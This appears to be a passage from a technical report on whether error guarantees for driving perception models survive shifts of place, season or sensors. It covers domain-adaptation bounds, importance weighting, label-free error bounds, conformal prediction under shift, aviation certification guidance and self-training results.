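The formula also assumes that city scores are roughly normally distributed and that all seven cities were picked at random from the same list. A company breaks the second assumption if it starts in dry cities with wide streets and then expands to a snowy one, or if it changes its sensors as it expands. On Waymo's data, the Karlsruhe detector scored 56 points below a locally trained one. An interval calculated from German cities with the same lidar would almost certainly not have included a loss that large.

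## What can learning theory guarantee after a shift?

When test data and operating data come from the same distribution, learning theory can guarantee a model's accuracy from the test set alone. After a shift, a guarantee also needs an assumption about how the new domain relates to the old one. Unlabelled recordings from the new domain can support part of that assumption, but checking the rest requires labels.

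The ordinary guarantee is short. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether an image shows a pedestrian, and its developers test it on n labelled images that they didn't use for training. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, the test error differs from the error in operation by at most

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 1.4 percentage points for any model and any roads. But the proof assumes independent draws from a single distribution, so the bound doesn't cover the Karlsruhe detector operating in Phoenix.

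Most of the theory below concerns binary classification. A detector outputs boxes, and its mAP isn't an average of per-example scores, so these results are only a guide for detectors.

### From source error to target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the bound that much of the later work builds on. It applies to any model h from a fixed class H, such as all possible settings of one network design. Let ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) be the shares of source and target inputs that h gets wrong. Let ε_S(h, g) and ε_T(h, g) be the shares on which two models h and g disagree. Counting these disagreements requires no labels.

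The bound uses two further quantities:

- The lowest joint error, λ, is the smallest value of ε_S(g) + ε_T(g) that any single model g in H can reach.
- The divergence, d, measures how differently the two domains look to models in H. Half of it, d/2, is the largest gap between source and target in how often any two models in H disagree.

Now let g be the model that reaches λ. The proof has four steps:

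1. If h is wrong on a target input, then either g is wrong too or the two disagree. So ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(g) + ε_T(h, g).
2. By the definition of d, the two models disagree at most d/2 more often in the target than in the source. So ε_T(h, g) ≤ ε_S(h, g) + d/2.
3. If they disagree on a source input, at least one of them is wrong. So ε_S(h, g) ≤ ε_S(h) + ε_S(g).
4. Together, these give ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d/2 + ε_S(g) + ε_T(g), which is

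ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d/2 + λ

An ordinary test set gives the source error. Unlabelled recordings are enough to estimate the divergence, because it depends on how well a suitable classifier can tell source inputs from target inputs. If the classifier never makes a mistake, d/2 is 1 and the bound allows any error. A richer class H gives a larger divergence. If H contains only the models "always yes" and "always no", the divergence is zero for any two domains.

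### The term that needs target labels

λ includes the target error of the best joint model, and unlabelled data are compatible with any set of right answers. The earlier lidar example, in which the same points fit a short car and a long pickup equally well, shows how much this can hide. Since 80% of those vehicles are short in the source and 70% are long in the target, a model that answers "short" is wrong 20% of the time in the source and 70% in the target. A model that answers "long" is wrong 80% and 30% of the time. The lowest joint error is therefore 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9.

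The inputs in this example are identical in both domains, so the divergence is zero. Yet the error rises from 20% to 70%, and no number of unlabelled recordings would show any change.

Developers with some target labels can put an upper bound on λ by training one model on both domains and adding its errors on the two. The lidar detector that Tang and colleagues trained on a mixture of clear and snowy data came close to the best score in both conditions, so λ there was probably not much larger than the sum of the two in-domain errors. But developers can also use the target labels to measure the target error directly.

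### Reweighting the source data

Importance weighting avoids λ by assuming covariate shift. Let L(x) be the model's error on input x, which is then the same in both domains. The target error is

Σ p_T(x) L(x) = Σ p_S(x) × [p_T(x)/p_S(x)] × L(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the source domain in which each input has the weight w(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x). Developers can therefore estimate the target error from labelled source data by giving more weight to inputs that are more common in the target than in the source. With the correct weights, the estimate is right on average.

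Suppose that 1% of source frames and 30% of target frames are wet, and that wet frames look alike in both places. The error rates here are invented.

| | Dry frames | Wet frames |
|---|---|---|
| Share of source | 99% | 1% |
| Share of target | 70% | 30% |
| Weight | 0.70/0.99 = 0.707 | 0.30/0.01 = 30 |
| Model's error | 5% | 20% |

The source error is 0.99 × 5% + 0.01 × 20% = 5.15%. The weighted average is 0.99 × 0.707 × 5% + 0.01 × 30 × 20% = 9.5%, which is the true target error.

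The estimate is much less precise, though, because only 100 of the 10,000 source frames are wet, and they determine most of the result. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which in the example is 10,000²/94,950, or about 1,050 frames. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Maia Polo and Vicente, 2020) connects this measure to a bound on the target error.

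Even that is optimistic here, because the formula ignores where the errors occur. The standard error is about 1.2 points for the weighted estimate, but would be 0.9 with 1,050 labelled target frames. If the 100 wet frames come from only two rainy drives, and scores within a drive have a correlation of 0.05, the design effect makes them equivalent to about 29 independent frames.

When source and target differ in several independent ways, the reductions in effective sample size multiply. If half of the target frames but only 5% of the source frames are dark, whether or not it is raining, the effective sample size drops from 1,050 to about 200. Maia Polo and Vicente prove that, with exact weights, taking more features into account can never increase the effective sample size. This is a serious problem for camera images, which have millions of pixel values. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting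 under Covariate Shift* (2026) instead calculates weights from learned features that are meant to keep only what matters for the prediction. But if the features drop something that does matter, the covariate shift assumption may no longer hold for them.

Weighting can also fail when the source covers the whole target but has too little data near the target's edges. In *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, Cortes, Mansour and Mohri trained a simple classifier on clusters of points, with known weights. When the source clusters were 0.3 times as wide as the target clusters, the error stayed near 50% even with 5,000 training points. When they were 0.75 times as wide, the classifier learned quickly. The paper also shows that, for bell-shaped distributions, the weights have finite variance only if the source is more than about 0.71 times as wide as the target.

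### Inputs the source never had

Now suppose that the change is snow instead of rain, with snow in 30% of target frames and in none of the source frames. The weight of a snowy frame would be 0.30/0, which is undefined, and the source has no snowy frames to weight. The source data provide no information about the right answers for snowy frames. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves this for any set of inputs that the source never produces.

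The 70% of target frames without snow contribute 0.7 × 5% = 3.5 percentage points of error, and the snowy frames contribute anywhere from 0 to 30 points. The target error can therefore only be narrowed to between 3.5% and 33.5%.

The usual diagnostic, effective sample size, does not detect this problem. Every source frame has a weight of 0.7, so the effective sample size is the full 10,000. If a program rescales the weights to average 1, as is common, it reports an error of 5%. The average before rescaling is 0.7, which reveals the problem because correct weights average 1 whenever the source covers the target. But this check requires good weight estimates, which are difficult to get for images.

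### Why covariate shift isn't enough

The bound gives a useful guarantee if both the divergence and λ are small. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that assuming covariate shift can't replace either condition for a learner with labelled source data and unlabelled target data.

Their simplest example uses closely spaced, numbered points on a line as inputs. The source contains only the odd points, for which the right answer is always "no", and the target contains only the even points. Each model in the class answers "yes" up to some threshold and "no" beyond it, so two models disagree only between their thresholds. That stretch contains nearly equal shares of the odd and even points, which makes the divergence tiny. The covariate shift assumption holds because no input occurs in both domains.

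Suppose there are two possible targets, one where the right answer at every even point is "no" and one where it is "yes". The learner receives the same data in both cases. Whatever it answers at an even point is wrong in one of them, so its two error rates add up to 100% and at least one is 50% or more. In general, for every learner and any sample sizes, there is some set of right answers that gives the learner at least a 50% chance of an error rate of at least 50%.

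Like the odd and even points, camera images from Phoenix and Karlsruhe form two sets with no members in common. Assuming that identical images have the same right answer therefore tells us almost nothing about one city's images from the other's. In practice, engineers rely on the stronger assumption that similar images have similar answers.

Reweighting can also make a model worse. In another example from Ben-David and colleagues, source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With one choice of their parameter, the right answer is "yes" up to 0.85, "no" from there to 0.95, and "yes" again above 0.95. The best single-threshold model for the source answers "yes" up to 0.85 and "no" above it, so it is wrong only on the top 5% of inputs. If the target consists entirely of inputs above 0.95, this model is always wrong, while a model trained on reweighted data moves its threshold to 1 and is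 always right. But if the right answer in that region is "no" in the target, the original model is always right and the reweighted one always wrong. The data available for training are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to decide whether to reweight.

These theorems rule out a guarantee, but they don't show that adaptation usually fails. The proofs use labels chosen to defeat the learner, and the labels for real roads aren't chosen that way. Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* contains a more positive result. In some settings, most of the data can be unlabelled target data, and the learner needs only the ordinary number of labelled source examples. The total amount of data needed still grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions.

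### Aligned features and a useless model

Many adaptation methods try to reduce the bound by learning features that look the same in both domains. If they succeed, the divergence between those features is zero, and only the source error and λ remain. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) showed in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* how this approach can still fail completely.

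In their example, source inputs lie between −1 and 0, and the right answer is "yes" above −0.5. Target inputs lie between 1 and 2, and the right answer is "yes" below 1.5. A model that answers "yes" between −0.5 and 1.5 is perfect in both domains, so λ is zero. Suppose a network then adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both domains now fill the range from 0 to 1 evenly, so no classifier can tell them apart. But the right answer is now "yes" above 0.5 in the source and "yes" below 0.5 in the target. Any model that uses these features is wrong on each value in exactly one domain, so a model with perfect source accuracy has a target error of 100%.

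The bound still holds because the alignment has raised λ from 0 to 1, but the developers see only perfect source accuracy and perfectly matched features.

When the frequencies of the right answers differ, perfect alignment makes some error unavoidable. Suppose that 5% of source images and 30% of target images show a cyclist. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, any model using them answers "cyclist" equally often in both. It can't match both 5% and 30%, so its two error rates must add up to at least 25 points. Zhao and colleagues prove a more general lower bound that also covers imperfect alignment:

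ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ (D_Y − D_Z)²

Here D_Y is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two domains' answer frequencies, and D_Z is the same distance between their features. Both range from 0 to 1, and the bound applies when D_Y is at least as large as D_Z. For the cyclists, the formula gives only about 4 points, so the bound is far from tight.

A further test of the idea used three datasets of handwritten or photographed digits whose digit frequencies differ. With a standard feature-aligning method, target accuracy rose within the first ten training iterations and then slowly declined, while source accuracy kept improving. A developer without target labels couldn't measure that decline, and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

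### What a change of place, season or sensors breaks

Each kind of move breaks different assumptions, which depend on what the model predicts.

| Change | Does the same input keep its right answer? | Does the source cover the target's inputs? | Can one model serve both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Not for hidden car lengths, road markings or the side of traffic | Partly | Often for finding cars, but not for choosing a lane if the image doesn't reveal the country |
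| Season | Mostly | Not if the source has no snow | Probably |
| Sensors | Yes for boxes in the image, no for distance judged from one image | Usually not | Yes, if the input contains enough information about the rig |

A change of place is the worst case for importance weighting. For example, it would apply the relation between laser points and car length learned from German data to American cars, for which that relation may differ. For a change of season, covariate shift is a reasonable assumption, but the source data may contain no examples resembling the new season to reweight.

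A change of sensors involves a trade-off between the two assumptions. If the developers add the camera's height to the input of a model that judges distance from one image, the same input again corresponds to the same distance in the source and target data, so covariate shift holds. But every target input then contains a height of 1.2 m, which no source input contains, so the other assumption fails. Adding the country to a lane model's input has the same effect. Training on data from several rigs or countries reduces the problem, but the new rig or country still has to resemble those in the data.

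### Distances that don't require overlap

Some bounds depend on how far apart the source and target inputs are rather than on how much they overlap. The Wasserstein distance, W, is the smallest average distance the source inputs must move for their distribution to match the target's. If dusk darkens every image by the same small amount, W equals that amount, even though a classifier may be able to separate the domains perfectly.

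Shen, Qu and colleagues (2017), in *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation*, use this distance in a bound for models whose output changes gradually. If moving an input by one unit changes a model's output by at most K, then the disagreement between two such models changes by at most 2K. Replacing d/2 in the second step of the earlier proof gives

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + 2K × W + λ

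This bound can distinguish light snow from heavy snow, even if the source has neither. But K is very hard to calculate for a large network and may be enormous. The bound also still includes λ, and *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation with Optimal Transport* (2016) points out that reducing W doesn't make λ small. In the lidar example, λ is 0.9 even though W is zero.

### Guarantees for the worst distribution within a distance

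Another approach is to calculate the highest error that a model could have in any domain within a chosen distance ρ of the source. If the distance covers both inputs and right answers, λ disappears from the formula. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, do this with the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Their method needs only a model's errors on source data, so it works for networks of any size. For small enough ρ, the target error is at most

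ε_S + 2C√(ε_S(1 − ε_S)) + ρ²(2 − ρ²)(1 − 2ε_S), where C = ρ(1 − ρ²)√(2 − ρ²)

In the example with wet frames, ρ² = 1 − √(0.99 × 0.70) − √(0.01 × 0.30) = 0.113, so ρ is about 0.34. With a source error of 5.15%, the formula guarantees a target error of at most 42%, while the true target error is 9.5%. The guarantee is loose because it also covers every other shift of the same size, including shifts that change the right answers.

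A developer also has to know ρ, but Weber and colleagues describe estimating it from data as largely an open problem, even under covariate shift. If the right answers may change as well, the developer can't determine the full distance from unlabelled data. If the target consists entirely of inputs that the source lacks, ρ is 1 and the method guarantees nothing.

### Theory from 2026

In "testable learning with distribution shift", a newer approach, the algorithm receives labelled source data and unlabelled target data, and either returns a model or rejects the target. It must return a model if the inputs have the same distribution in both domains. Any model it returns has a target error of at most λ plus the lowest possible source error plus a small margin.

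An algorithm that refuses when it lacks evidence is attractive for safety, but it would have to accept the lidar example because the inputs are identical, even though the model could be wrong on 70% of the target. The efficient algorithms known so far also cover only simple classes of models, such as linear classifiers on bell-shaped data.

*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) removes the source-error term from the guarantee. The target error of the trained model h is at most λ if, for every model f in the class, h disagrees with f on target inputs no more often than f is wrong in the source. This follows because h can only be wrong in the target where f is wrong or where h and f disagree. If one model is best in both domains and has a 5% error in each, the guarantee improves from 15% to 10%, apart from the small margin. Checking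 the condition needs no target labels, but the guarantee still includes λ, which Stavropoulos notes is unavoidable in the worst case.

A few target labels don't necessarily help in theory either. *Rural Readiness* (2026) analyses new domains chosen by an adversary. In this worst case, labelled target examples reduce the need for source data only once there are enough of them to learn from the target alone. For noisy labels, that number grows with 1/ε², where ε is the tolerated excess error, so halving ε requires four times as many. Real shifts can be much easier to handle. Ten labelled scenes recovered most of the performance that the Karlsruhe detector lost on Waymo's data.

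*Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) uses several source domains to derive a bound for a domain that nobody has recorded yet. The bound has separate terms for changes in answer frequencies and in features. Developers can measure these terms between their existing cities, but they need data from the new city to measure the last term, the Wasserstein distance from the new domain to a mixture of the old ones.

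*Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale* (2026) argues that existing adaptation theory also can't adequately analyse the errors of models pretrained on huge general collections, partly because its measures of similarity can become infinite when source and target barely overlap. For example, a bound that compares only the summer drives of Mallak and Maalouf with their other test environments ignores the information already in the pretrained features, so it can't explain why the models that used those features performed so well.

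## Can such a guarantee be computed for a real perception model?

For image classifiers, researchers can now compute error bounds that stay below 100% after many real shifts. But the bounds are loose, and they depend on an assumption that researchers can check only with labels from the target domain.

The classic bound usually gives no information. Suppose a classifier misclassifies 1% of frames when separating summer from winter. The usual proxy for the divergence is then 2 × (1 − 2 × 0.01) = 1.96. The bound adds half of this, 0.98, to the source error and λ, the lowest joint error. With a source error of 0.05, the bound is at least 1.03, so it rules out no error rate. To get a bound of 20%, even with λ at zero, the classifier would have to misclassify 42.5% of frames, which is little better than guessing.

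This stand-in only illustrates the term in the theorem. The theorem uses the largest gap over all pairs of models, while the stand-in comes from one trained classifier. A better classifier might separate the seasons more cleanly, so a low value would not provide a guarantee.

### Bounds for neural networks

Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, reviewed 25 published bounds. None of the papers calculated its whole bound. All but three of the bounds have a term that requires target labels, even under covariate shift and with a source that covers the whole target.

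To get numbers, they used PAC-Bayes bounds, which apply to the average error of networks drawn at random from a distribution, not to one particular network. The developer chooses one distribution over the network's weights, the prior, without using the data that will evaluate the bound. Training produces a second distribution, the posterior. The version with importance weighting is

target error ≤ (1/γ) × weighted source error + β × (KL + ln(1/δ)) / (2γ(1 − γ)m)

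Here KL measures how far the posterior is from the prior, β is the largest importance weight, m is the number of labelled source examples used for the bound, and γ is a constant between 0 and 1. With a weighted error of 5%, γ = 0.5, m = 50,000, β = 11 and δ = 0.05, the second term alone is 220% if KL is 5,000. If KL is 100, the second term is 4.5% and the whole bound is 14.5%.

Breitholtz and Johansson kept the KL divergence small by training the network briefly on part of the data and centring the prior on the resulting weights. They then trained on all the data, but evaluated the bound only on the part that the prior hadn't used. They tested four bounds on two binary classification tasks, one using images of digits and the other chest X-rays. Without the pretrained prior, all four bounds were above 100%. With it, some became informative. The tightest bound contained a term that needs target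 labels, and the importance-weighted bound was nearly as tight.

The conditions were very favourable because the researchers mixed two datasets in each task, so that the source covered the target and no weight exceeded about 11, and assumed that the weights were exact. If a summer dataset contains no snow, β is not finite for snowy frames and this bound can't be used.

### Replacing the unknown answers with a critic

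Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, bound the error of one trained model instead of every model in a class. The method has four steps:

1. Take the trained model and freeze its features, the internal values from which it computes its answers.
2. Train a second classifier, the critic, on those features or on the model's raw class scores. Its training rewards agreement with the model on source images and disagreement on target images.
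3. On images held back from training, subtract the rate of disagreement in the source from the rate in the target. The result is the disagreement discrepancy, Δ.
4. Add Δ and a margin for sampling error to the model's source error.

With n_S source and n_T target images, the bound is

ε_T ≤ ε_S + Δ + √((n_S + 4n_T) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T))

Suppose the model is wrong on 5% of source images, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of source and 22% of target images. Then Δ is 20 points. With 10,000 images from each domain and δ = 0.01, the margin is 3.4 points and the bound is 28.4%.

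The bound is only "almost" provable because it assumes that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as the one the true answers would give. The researchers argue that the true answers weren't chosen to make the model fail, so a critic trained for that purpose should usually produce a larger discrepancy. They also note that, apart from sampling error, the assumption is equivalent to the bound. The evidence for it is therefore empirical.

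That evidence comes from 11 image-classification datasets, including satellite and medical images but no driving data. The bound held in 99% of cases when the critic used the class scores, and the predicted accuracy was off by an average of 15 points. Using the full features made the bound hold in every case, but the predicted accuracy was then off by an average of 28 points.

The bound held in only 75% of cases when the critic used the class scores of models trained to make source and target features indistinguishable. Such training removes the differences that the critic depends on. In the earlier example from Zhao and colleagues, the aligned features lead to a target error of 100%, but every critic has a discrepancy of zero, so the bound on the error would be almost zero.

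The method also fails on the earlier lidar example with short cars and long pickups. Δ is zero there, so the bound stays near 20% while the true error is 70%. *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) gives a more general version that adds λ for such cases, but sets λ to zero in practice because calculating it requires target labels.

### Tighter bounds and better critics

Mishra and Liu also tried to make the bound less pessimistic. Where the domains overlap, the original method rewards the critic both for agreeing and for disagreeing with the model on similar images. They trained a classifier to recognise the domain and gave less weight to disagreement on target images that resembled source images. With class scores, and without domain-aligned training, this lowered the average gap from 15.3 to 11.9 points. But the share of valid bounds fell from 98.9% to 93.4%, and the chosen δ allowed only 1% to fail.

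Training the critic can also go wrong. The number of disagreements isn't a smooth function, so the method optimises a substitute loss instead. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues proved in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) that with more than two classes, the original substitute can miss the largest discrepancy even with unlimited data. With ten classes, this happens for inputs between about 0.56 and 1 times as common in the source as in the target. Disagreeing on those inputs would increase the discrepancy, but the substitute loss favours agreement, so the resulting bound looks tighter and may be false.

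Their replacement loss yielded a larger discrepancy than the original loss in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. But with both losses, the bounds failed more often than they should have when δ, the allowed probability that a bound is wrong, was small. Rosenfeld and Garg had found no such excess, but they excluded models trained to align the domains, which may explain the difference. The excess failures matter for a safety case because it needs a small δ.

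### Prediction sets under shift

Conformal prediction produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, rather than bounding the error rate. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) describes the standard procedure, which needs labelled calibration data that the model wasn't trained on. Suppose a model estimates the distance to 999 cars in the calibration data. For 90% coverage, the developer sorts the errors from smallest to largest and takes the one at position 1,000 × 0.9 = 900. If that error is 2.1 m, an interval of ±2.1 m around the next estimate contains the true distance with a probability of at least 90%.

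This requires the calibration cars and the next car to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A move from summer to winter breaks this condition. *KMM-CP* (2026) restates a 2019 theorem by Tibshirani and colleagues showing how to restore coverage under covariate shift. The method weights each calibration error by the importance weight from the previous section and takes a weighted quantile. The source distribution must cover the target distribution, and the guarantee is exact only if the weights are known.

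The calculation also includes the new input's own weight and treats its error as infinite. In the earlier example, wet frames have a weight of 30 and dry ones 0.707. With 10,000 calibration frames, a new wet frame accounts for 0.3% of the total weight. With 100 calibration frames, one of them wet, it accounts for 30/130, or 23%. That is more than the 10% allowed to fall outside the interval, so the interval becomes infinite, which is useless but not misleading.

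Even with exact weights, the guarantee is for average coverage over the target frames. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) notes that weighting does not ensure good coverage under each condition. If 30% of target frames are wet, coverage of 97% on dry frames and 74% on wet ones averages about 90%.

*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the approach to shifts in which the right answers change too, provided the true shift belongs to a family of weight functions chosen in advance. A developer could include a change to longer cars in the family, but only if they expected it before the move.

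For driving, *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) applies the standard method to object boxes and classes. It warns that changes in weather, light or sensors can break the guarantee, reports that a test on a second driving dataset showed the effect in practice, and leaves weighting to future work. Weighting would not help with a pedestrian for whom the detector predicted no box, because the intervals apply only to predicted boxes.

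### Estimates without a guarantee

Other methods use unlabelled target data to estimate accuracy without bounding it. The simplest uses the model's average confidence on that data as its estimated accuracy. Average thresholded confidence sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source examples below it equals the known source error. If 5% of source examples are wrong and 5% have a confidence below 0.62, the threshold is 0.62. If 12% of target examples are below that threshold, the estimated target error is 12%.

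Rosenfeld and Garg compared such methods with their bound. These results leave out models trained to align the domains.

| Method | Average gap to true accuracy (points) | Cases with accuracy overestimated | Average overestimate in those cases (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 88% | 11.8 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 6.7 | 70% | 8.4 |
| Confidence optimal transport | 6.9 | 74% | 8.5 |
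| Disagreement discrepancy, class scores | 15.0 | 1% | 0.1 |

On average, thresholded confidence came more than twice as close to the true accuracy as the bound did, but it usually overestimated accuracy, which is the more dangerous error. The overestimates grew as true accuracy fell, so the estimates were worst after the largest shifts. Adjusting the estimates to be more cautious, using results from the other datasets, made them less accurate than the bound, and they still fell short of the intended reliability.

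A model can be confidently wrong, so its confidence is an unreliable guide to its accuracy. Comparing the predictions of two independently trained models does not rely on confidence, and more disagreement often indicates lower accuracy. But both models can make the same mistake. Two detectors trained on data from Karlsruhe would probably both predict the dimensions of German cars for American ones, so comparing them would not reveal the error.

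*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) observes that research on label-free estimation has mostly made strong assumptions about where the change comes from. In practice, the population and the quality of the data can change together, for example when a vehicle with a new camera enters a new country.

### Estimates for detectors

A detector is harder to assess than a classifier because a missed object produces no box and no confidence score. *Bounding Box Stability against Feature Dropout Reflects Detector Generalization across Environments* (2024) instead measures how far the boxes move when some of the detector's internal values are randomly switched off. For vehicle detection, the researchers made 500 labelled sample sets by transforming images from ten sources. They used the 450 sets from nine sources to fit a formula relating box stability to mAP, then applied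 it to estimate mAP on real images from the tenth.

This still requires labels for the other nine sources, and the formula must also hold for the last source, whose kind of shift may not appear in those nine. Boxes can also be stable but wrong, since a detector may consistently give every car in Phoenix the length of a Volkswagen Golf, including cars that are longer.

*Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (2025) also estimates detection performance without target labels, and uses artificially corrupted images to create its example shifts. Another weakness of such estimators is that a formula fitted to some models may not suit a new architecture. The estimator in *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) adapts to each model, but still learns from labelled examples of shift.

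*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) estimates a radar detector's error rate by comparing its outputs with how often each right answer occurs in its training data. Most of the estimates were within 10 percentage points of the true value, and they were less sensitive to changes in the detector's outputs than average confidence was. Ten points is too large an error for checking a requirement like the earlier one, to find a stop sign in 95% of frames. The training frequencies may also be wrong for a new place if the mix of objects there differs.

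Formal bounds for detectors exist too. *Towards Unsupervised Model Selection for Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2024) proves one that includes the source error, the mismatch between domains and an unspecified constant. The constant doesn't affect the ranking of candidate detectors, but computing a guaranteed error rate would require its value.

### Generalisation bounds in aviation

Aviation Today (2021) reported that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) described guaranteeing adequate performance on unseen operational data as the main challenge. By then, EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops autonomous flight software, had published a report on neural networks. EASA called the report a first major step towards "learning assurance", its proposed process for showing that a trained model does what it should.

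EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning expects applicants to propose generalisation bounds and then verify them with test data. It defines such a bound as a promise that, with probability above 1 − δ, the gap between a model's error on its training data and its expected error is less than ε. One formula it gives for the gap is

√((d ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n)

where n is the number of training examples and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns of answers a type of model can fit. For d = 1 million, which is low for a modern network, a gap of 5 points would require about 3.5 billion examples. The concept paper accordingly finds that such bounds are often too large for neural networks unless the amount of training data is unreasonable, though it doesn't rule out sharper ones in the foreseeable future.

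In the meantime, it accepts bounds that are calculated from a large separate test set and don't depend on the model's complexity. The Hoeffding bound in the previous section is one example. Such bounds are practical but hold only while the operational data match the test data.

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), the second report by EASA and Daedalean, states that any performance guarantee requires the inputs to fit the distribution identified during development. It proposes monitoring the inputs in operation, and warns that evaluating several models on the same test set can invalidate the guarantee unless developers carefully control this reuse.

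None of this is an approval based on a bound. The second report states that it creates no expectation of future certification, and the concept paper says it is neither definitive nor detailed guidance. Daedalean calls its joint reports with EASA "pre-work" for certification, and describes a 2022 report with the US Federal Aviation Administration, which included flight tests, the same way. A report hosted by EASA says more research is needed to find efficient and practicable ways to comply.

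### Bounds as supporting evidence

A bound can still help a safety case because developers must state what they assume about the target domain, and a reviewer can then challenge that assumption. A large disagreement discrepancy is also a useful warning, and developers can compute it before labelling any target frames. It means that a simple alternative model fits the source data about as well as the original model does, but if the alternative is right, the original makes many errors in the target domain.

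The case against using a bound to accept a system is stronger. The 99% success rate of Rosenfeld and Garg's method is an average over benchmark shifts in image classification, not the probability that the bound holds for a detector in Phoenix. Collecting more unlabelled data doesn't test the critical assumption, and training a model to align the domains can make the bound look better while making it less reliable. *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (2026) instead bounds the error across many domains, but its guarantee requires the numbers of domains and samples to tend to infinity, while a developer may have data from only six cities.

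Labels also give a much tighter guarantee. At the same 1% risk of being wrong, 1,000 independent labelled target frames would limit the true error rate to at most 4.8 percentage points above the measured one, with no assumption about how the domains relate. The same number of frames from only a few drives would give a weaker guarantee, because frames from the same drive are not independent. If developers can't afford to label every stratum, they could use the discrepancy to decide which strata to label first.

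## How does adaptation without labels work, and how much does it recover?

Developers can also use unlabelled recordings from a new domain to change the model itself, which is called unsupervised domain adaptation. In published tests, it has recovered between almost none and three quarters of the lost accuracy, and some methods made the model worse. Much of the reported gain comes from better training on the old data, which requires no recordings from the new domain.

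### The share of the gap closed

Results from different studies are easiest to compare as the share of the gap that adaptation closes:

gap closed = (adapted − unadapted) / (in-domain − unadapted)

All three scores come from the same target test set. A value of 0% means adaptation left the score unchanged, 100% means it did as well as training on labelled target data, and a negative value means it made performance worse. The formula also works for errors, where lower is better, because both differences change sign.

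*ST3D* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2021) adapted a lidar detector from Waymo's American data to KITTI's German data. The detector's average precision for cars rose from 27.5 to 61.8, while a detector trained on KITTI's labels scored 73.5. Adaptation therefore closed 34.3 points of the 46.0-point gap, or 75%.

The result depends on the quality of both reference models. If the unadapted model is poorly trained, the gap is wider than it needs to be, and some of the improvement attributed to adaptation could have come from better training. A fair baseline therefore includes every improvement that doesn't need target data.

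### Self-training

ST3D is a form of self-training, in which a model produces its own labels for the target domain:

1. Train a detector, the teacher, on labelled source data.
2. Run the teacher on unlabelled target recordings and keep its confident boxes as labels, known as pseudo-labels.
3. Train a second detector, the student, on the pseudo-labels. The student usually sees distorted versions of the recordings, so it can't simply copy the teacher.
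4. Update the teacher from the student and repeat.

Many versions update the teacher's weights after every training step to α × teacher + (1 − α) × student, with α close to 1. The teacher's weights are then a running average of the student's recent weights, which evens out the errors of individual steps.

A detector can classify a car with high confidence and still draw a badly fitting box, so Yang and colleagues added an output that estimates each box's IoU with the true box. They use boxes with an estimate of at least 0.6 as pseudo-labels, treat those below 0.25 as background, and ignore the rest during training.

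| Move | Unadapted | Adapted | In-domain | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo to KITTI | 27.5 | 61.8 | 73.5 | 75% |
| nuScenes to KITTI | 17.9 | 54.1 | 73.5 | 65% |
| Waymo to Lyft | 54.3 | 59.2 | 68.8 | 34% |
| Waymo to nuScenes | 17.2 | 20.2 | 34.9 | 17% |

The paper reports that adapting from nuScenes to KITTI closed 59.5% of the gap, but its own scores give 65%. With a second detector, PV-RCNN, adapting from Waymo to nuScenes closed only 9%. Yang and colleagues conclude that adapting from a dense lidar to a sparse one is much harder than the reverse. This is probably because the teacher makes more labeling mistakes when scans contain fewer points.

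Much of the 75% also comes from a step that uses no German data. Before self-training, the researchers randomly stretched and shrank the cars in the Waymo scenes, along with the laser points on them. This alone raised the score on KITTI from 27.5 to 54.7. Against that fairer baseline, self-training closed 38% of the remaining gap, assuming the resizing wouldn't change the in-domain score.

Self-training without the random resizing reached only 34.8, closing 16% of the gap. The teacher had drawn American-sized boxes around German cars, and the student learned them. The recordings alone could not correct this error. When the researchers first matched the mean size of German cars, a figure from outside the recordings, self-training reached 73.4, level with the in-domain detector.

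### Aligning features

Feature alignment tries to make the two domains look the same inside the network. The usual method is adversarial, meaning that two networks train against each other:

1. A feature network turns each image into internal values, and a detector uses them to find objects.
2. A domain classifier receives the same values and guesses whether the image comes from the source or the target.
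3. Training improves the classifier's guesses.
4. Training also adjusts the feature network so that the detector does well on labelled source images while the classifier fails.

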